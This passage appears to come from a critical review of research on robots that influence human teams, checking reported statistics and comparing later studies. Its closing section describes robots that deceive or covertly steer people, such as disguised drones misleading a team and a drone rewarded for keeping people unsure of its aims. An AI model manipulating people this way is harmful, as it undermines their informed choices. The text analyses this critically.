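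Whether chance could explain the gaps between strategies depends on what the ± figures measure. With four players and two goals, Li and colleagues report average game lengths of 305.08 ± 49.48 steps for targeting the closest player and 231.42 ± 44.69 for blocking. They call the second number in each pair a standard deviation, which describes how much individual games vary. If so, the standard errors of the two averages are about 7 and 6 steps, and the gap of 74 is much too large to put down to chance. But the same column of figures for a single goal includes 123.58 ± 9.56, and game lengths could hardly vary by only ten steps when people start from random points on a board 500 units wide. The numbers look like standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average. If they are, the gap of 74 steps has a standard error of about 67 if the two sets of games are treated as independent,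 and chance could easily have produced it. Li and colleagues used the same starting positions for each strategy, so they could have got a more precise result by comparing the strategies game by game, but they report only the averages. Li's thesis repeats the figures and still labels them standard deviations.

### Leading a team to the best goal

The last task is a small version of the rescue mission. Only the robot knows which goal is best, and it succeeds if the team captures that goal before any other and within the time limit. In one sample game, the robot moves toward player 3, and the people converge on the best goal within 60 steps. The baselines for this task are moving randomly, going straight to the best goal and staying there, and going to the player farthest from the best goal to try to bring that player back. All the games had four players, and the table shows the share of 100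 games in which each strategy succeeded.

| Strategy | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target the closest player | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Target the most influential leader | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Random moves | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Go straight to the best goal | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Go to the farthest player | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

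The differences in success rate between the network-based policies and going straight to the goal are indistinguishable from chance. The largest is 0.06, with three goals, and it favours going straight. A success rate p measured over 100 games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 0.05 when p is near one half and 0.04 when p is near 0.2. The standard error of the difference between two strategies is therefore about 0.07 with two goals and 0.06 with six.

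Li and colleagues acknowledge that going straight to the goal is a very strong method when there are few goals. They argue that the graph's advantage gradually becomes dominant as the number of goals increases, and the Stanford AI Lab post has a similar conclusion. To give this claim its best chance, we can take the better of the two graph-based policies in each column and subtract the success rate for going straight to the goal, which gives −0.01, −0.04, +0.04, +0.03 and +0.01. The graph-based policy moves ahead at four goals, but its advantage then shrinks as goals are added, contrary to the claim. With six goals, targeting the most influential leader has the lowest success rate of all five strategies, just below random moves. Li and colleagues note that the strategies' results converge as the game gets harder, and they suggest that success then depends more on where everyone starts. This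 explanation is reasonable, but it counts against their claim that a robot most needs to understand the team's structure in complex games.

Adding up the columns reduces the noise. Over all 500 games, targeting the closest player and going straight to the goal each succeeded 175 times. Targeting the most influential leader succeeded 168 times, moving randomly 155, and going to the farthest player 133. The 20-game gap between the two best strategies and random moves is only about 1.3 standard errors.

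Random moves are a useful baseline because they do about as well as picking a goal blindly, which would find the best goal in 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and 17% of games as the number of goals rises from two to six. A robot that knows the best goal and goes directly to it beats those figures by at most ten percentage points, so the simulated people may be too hard to lead for the test to separate good leaders from mediocre ones. Li and colleagues say the direct strategy does well because it signals where the robot is heading, but these simulated people don't interpret signals. If the robot counts as part of the crowd, it shifts the crowd's centre toward the best goal just by standing there. Standing beside the farthest player would shift the centre away from the best goal, which would also explain why that strategy did worst.

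About 2,000 games per strategy would be enough to detect a true difference between 0.28 and 0.32 with the usual 80% reliability, and running that many is feasible when every player is a program. A more sensitive measure would also help, since a success rate counts a near miss the same as a game the team was never close to winning. In their poster, Kwon and colleagues measured the time a team took to reach the preferred goal. Their robot used a simpler rule. Depending on who the most influential leader was, it either hovered around that leader or went directly to the goal. The robot shortened the average time across different numbers of players and goals, but the poster compares it only with a robot that follows and one that moves at random, not with one that always goes straight to the goal.

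## Tests with real people and later research on robots that influence humans

The distraction and leading results come from games with simulated people. Li and colleagues also tested their method on human players, but mostly in a different game, where players chase one another instead of agreeing on a goal.

### The predator-prey game

The players in this game form a chain in which player 1 hunts player 2, player 2 hunts player 3, and so on. Players catch their prey by colliding with it and try to avoid their own predator. Nobody hunts player 1, the top predator. The robot joins the game and tries to become the top predator by catching player 1.

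The robot infers who is hunting whom with the same kind of player-player module as before. Since the player at the bottom of the chain has no prey, the researchers added a "no prey" option. The network scores this option by taking the same player's movements as both inputs. They trained the network on 1,000 simulated games with three players, the smallest number that allows someone to be both predator and prey. It was about 96% accurate on human data and only slightly less accurate in larger games.

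The robot then has to find the player with no predator for itself, and it chooses moves that raise its own predicted score as that player's predator. All players move three units per step, so the robot no longer has the fivefold speed advantage it had in the leading and distraction tasks. The people don't know the robot's goal, so player 1 has no instruction to run away from it.

In simulation, the robot held the top predator for longer than either of two baselines in games with three or four players, but its performance dropped in games with five. The researchers then ran six games with people in each of two settings, with either two or three people alongside the robot. Each group played once, in random order, with each of three robots: the graph-based robot, one that headed for the centre of the group, and one that moved at random. The table gives the average number of steps a player spent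 in contact with its prey.

| Game | Player | Predator-prey graph | Centre of the group | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players | Robot | 231 ± 93 | 137 ± 102 | 7 ± 45 |
| Three players | Robot | 230 ± 164 | 657 ± 1,365 | 104 ± 101 |
| Three players | Player 1 | 132 ± 266 | 0 | 439 ± 859 |

The four-player game gives the best evidence that the graph helps with real people, because the graph-based robot did better than one that just stayed close to everybody. But this evidence is weak. If the ± figures are standard deviations over six games, the 94-step gap between the two has a standard error of about 57, so chance could have produced it. On the same assumption, the gap between the graph-based robot and one that moved randomly is more than five standard errors.

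With three players, heading for the centre gave a much higher average than using the graph, but the results varied enormously. Li and colleagues explain that the centre of a two-person group lies between the two people, so player 1 could not reach player 2 without running into the robot. Most of these games became stalemates in which everyone kept apart, but in two of the six, player 1 came close enough for the robot to catch. The researchers prefer to use the ratio of the robot's contact time to player 1's, which was 1.74 for the graph-based robot and 0.24 for random moves. But this ratio divides one very noisy average by another, and it is undefined for the centre strategy because player 1 never caught anyone.

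Some of the published numbers also don't fit the description of the trials. The unrounded figures for random moves in the four-player game are 7.13 ± 44.59, but six contact times that average 7.13 cannot have a standard deviation above about 17.5, even if five of them are zero. An average of six whole numbers must end in .00, .17, .33, .50, .67 or .83. The graph-based robot's averages do (229.67 and 230.83), but the two baseline robots' averages don't (657.44, 103.78, 136.64 and 7.13). The baseline averages may come from a different number of games, which would make the comparison less balanced than it appears. Li's thesis repeats these figures.

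Even at face value, these trials test chasing rather than leading. The robot had to find and catch a person, and nobody had to follow it or change their mind about where to go. Contact time also does not measure whether people changed what they did, which influence requires. The closest evidence of such a change is that player 1 caught player 2 for 132 steps when the graph-based robot was hunting player 1, compared with 439 when the robot moved at random. A hunted player may well have less time to hunt, but this difference is smaller than its standard error.

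### Alliances and tabletop robots

When Li and colleagues recruited five people for the predator-prey game, players who were not neighbours in the chain began to team up. Player 3, for example, is safer when player 1 keeps player 2 busy, so players 1 and 3 share an interest.

The robot's graph cannot represent such an alliance, because it gives each player at most one prey and each score depends on the movements of only two players. If players 1 and 3 corner player 2 together, one copy of the module receives movements that look like an ordinary chase, and another receives movements that look like two players ignoring each other. The alliance is visible only in the movements of all three players, which no module receives together, so more training data for the same modules would not solve the problem. Rescue volunteers could form similar groups, for example if two of them decide to stay together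 whichever island they choose.

The journal version has one demonstration of a robot trying to lead people, using small wheeled tabletop robots called Zooids. The researchers' program controlled one robot, and two people steered the other two by dragging icons on a computer screen. The team would earn a reward only if all three robots reached the same goal in time, and only the program knew which of the two goals was worth more. Li and colleagues provide a video and four snapshots from a 25-second run and call the results preliminary. They report no success rate or comparison with another strategy, so readers cannot tell whether the people would have chosen the same goal anyway. The demonstration does show that the method can control a physical robot while people steer its teammates.

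### What happens when people get used to the robot

Each group in the predator-prey trials played only one game with the graph-based robot, but a rescue team might work with the same drone for months and learn how it behaves. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Shahabedin Sagheb, Dylan Losey and colleagues list Li and colleagues' work among methods that succeed over short interactions, but argue that such influence fades as people adapt. They attribute this to fixed models of the human, which assume that a person will always respond to the same robot behaviour in the same way.

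They tested this on a car that used a Stackelberg planner, like the one in Sadigh's 2016 driving work, rather than the leader-follower graph. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver down. Each participant met it 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass, while 10 others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The drivers also made significantly more progress along the road by the end. They had practised without the robot car until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

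Li's 2023 thesis lists "insufficient modeling of human adaptation" as a limitation of most of its work on adapting to people, including the chapter on teams. Most of that work assumes that the preferences a robot is trying to capture stay the same, whereas people are highly adaptable. The leader-follower graph allows a person to change leaders during a game, but it doesn't model how people's willingness to follow the robot changes from one game to the next.

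Sagheb and colleagues propose a model with two hidden quantities. One, z, is the person's present strategy, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, determines how that strategy changes with experience. If s is the state of the road or room, a_R the robot's action and a_H the person's, then

a_H = π(s, z),

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ),

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ).

They argue that existing methods leave out the third equation. A robot that includes it can estimate whether cutting in front of a driver today will make the same driver speed up to block the robot next week. The robot cannot observe z or φ, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and plans under that uncertainty. Planning this way exactly soon takes too much computation.

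Their first user study of this approach therefore used an approximation. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower, while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a drone that used the Stackelberg planner and 25 with one that used the new method. The new drone's objective was

its usual reward + λ × (the person's uncertainty about what the drone wants),

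where λ sets how much that uncertainty is worth. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. The Stackelberg drone always gave way at the same distance, and it spent significantly more time backing up. It also backed up more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, as the theory predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

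In the second study, 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one. Each completed 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three planners: the Stackelberg planner, the same planner with random noise added, and a nearly exact version of the new framework. The new planner held drivers back more than the other two in both settings. It caused fewer collisions than either at the intersection and about as many as the noisy planner on the highway. Participants found it the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their driving more. The comparison with the noisy planner shows that random movement alone was not enough to hold drivers back as much.

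These results are less certain than the statistical tests in both studies suggest, because the tests count hundreds of encounters as separate observations even though many came from the same person. Both studies also involved one person at a time, and Sagheb and colleagues describe one robot influencing several people as an open question.

Another reason for caution in applying these findings to a rescue team is that the car and the drivers had conflicting goals. The car was rewarded for slowing drivers who earned points for making progress, so the drivers had reason to resist once they understood what it was doing. The rescue drone has the same goal as the volunteers. If they follow it and find survivors, they have a reason to follow it more readily next time, so repeated contact could strengthen its influence. A robot meant to distract a team works against the people it influences, as the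 car did, so its influence is more likely to fade.

### Newer robots that steer or guide people

A robot can also influence people in order to learn about them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, describe a robot that steers a person toward "critical decision points", where the person's next move will reveal what they are trying to do. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a model of how someone would pursue each one. It scores a situation s by

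M(s) = Σ D(π_i(s), π_j(s)),

where the sum runs over every pair of goals, π_i(s) is the distribution of next actions expected from someone pursuing goal i, and D measures how much two distributions differ. If every goal calls for the same next action, M is zero and the robot would learn nothing by watching. The robot looks several moves ahead, including the person's likely replies, and balances the information it expects to gain against progress on the task. Li and colleagues' planner leaves such replies out.

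Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. In simulations with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method added 0.7 unnecessary steps. A robot that only sought the most information added 7.0, often by fetching things the recipe didn't need.

The second test was a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots. The seeker let itself be seen so that the hider would swerve away, then moved out of sight so that the hider would return to its planned route at a point that revealed which route it was. In trials with physical robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer. But a researcher controlled the hider and followed one of the routes the seeker already knew. A researcher also played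 the cook in the physical kitchen tests, so neither experiment shows how people unfamiliar with the method would react.

Other robots guide someone who has presumably agreed to follow. In *LeadVLA*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to lead a particular person along a given route, such as taking a tourist to an airport terminal. The robot gets a verbal description of the follower, so it doesn't have to infer who is following. The hard part is keeping to the route while that person slows down, stops to take a phone call or wanders off.

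When a network predicted the robot's whole path directly, the follower's behaviour could distort the route, especially around turns. LeadVLA instead keeps the route fixed and learns how fast to move along it and how far to deviate locally. This raised the success rate from 17% to 40% on a benchmark of 108 simulated episodes. The training data included pairs of episodes that were identical except for which person the instruction named, so that the robot would wait when its follower stopped but keep going when a bystander did.

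In the hardest setting, with several people and repeated obstructions, the robot succeeded in 4% of episodes, compared with 75% for human operators with the same camera views. In tests on a physical humanoid robot, the system succeeded in 16 of 20 trials in the simplest setting and 4 of 20 with both an obstruction and a second person. Guiding even a willing follower is therefore still difficult when other people are around.

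### When influence becomes manipulation

The planner that leads a team to the best goal can also keep the team from reaching any goal if the designers change only its objective. Li and colleagues give a military example in which drones pose as enemy drones to stop the enemy team from reaching its goal.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four criteria that can help separate manipulation from ordinary influence: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system meets the first if it gains by changing what a person does. Both the rescue drone and the distracting one meet it, and the incentive is explicit because their objectives are written in terms of whom or what people will follow. This criterion therefore cannot separate the two drones.

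Intent is harder to judge. The designers of both robots clearly mean to change people's behaviour. The planner itself is a weaker case of intent than the Stackelberg car because it does not predict how anyone will react, though this difference should matter little to a person who ends up on the wrong island.

Covertness separates the two cases much better. One test of covertness is whether the robot would still succeed if everyone knew its objective. The rescue drone would probably do better, since volunteers who knew it had found survivors would have a good reason to follow it. It stays silent only because it has no way to communicate this. The disguised military drones would fail as soon as the enemy recognised them. By the same test, the drone in Sagheb and colleagues' study is closer to the distracting robot, because it is explicitly rewarded for keeping people unsure of its objective.

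The two cases also differ in the harm they could cause, but less clearly. The distracting robot is meant only to delay the team, while the rescue drone helps if its information is correct. But if a sensor error sends the drone to the wrong island, it could draw the whole team away from people who need help, and the volunteers couldn't question a decision it never stated. People therefore need a way to refuse even a robot that is meant to help them. The kitchen robot raises a milder concern. It saves the cook some work, but it also gets the cook to reveal a goal without asking, and the same technique helps the seeker catch someone who is trying to hide.

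In response to such worries, Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots near people will influence them whether or not their designers intend it. A car that always yields may teach drivers to be aggressive around it, and one that keeps cutting in may make them more defensive or more aggressive. On this view, designers should model and regulate these effects rather than ignore them.

This is a good argument for measuring influence, but a weaker one for maximising it. If a car yields too often, its designers can try to reduce that side effect, but a car rewarded for slowing people down will learn new ways to do it. In these studies, "regulate" also means only that the robot controls its own influence to increase its own reward. Regulation in the ordinary sense would let someone else set limits, for example by requiring robots to disclose their objectives or by forbidding them to gain from people's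 confusion. The second rule would exclude the method that worked best in the drone study.
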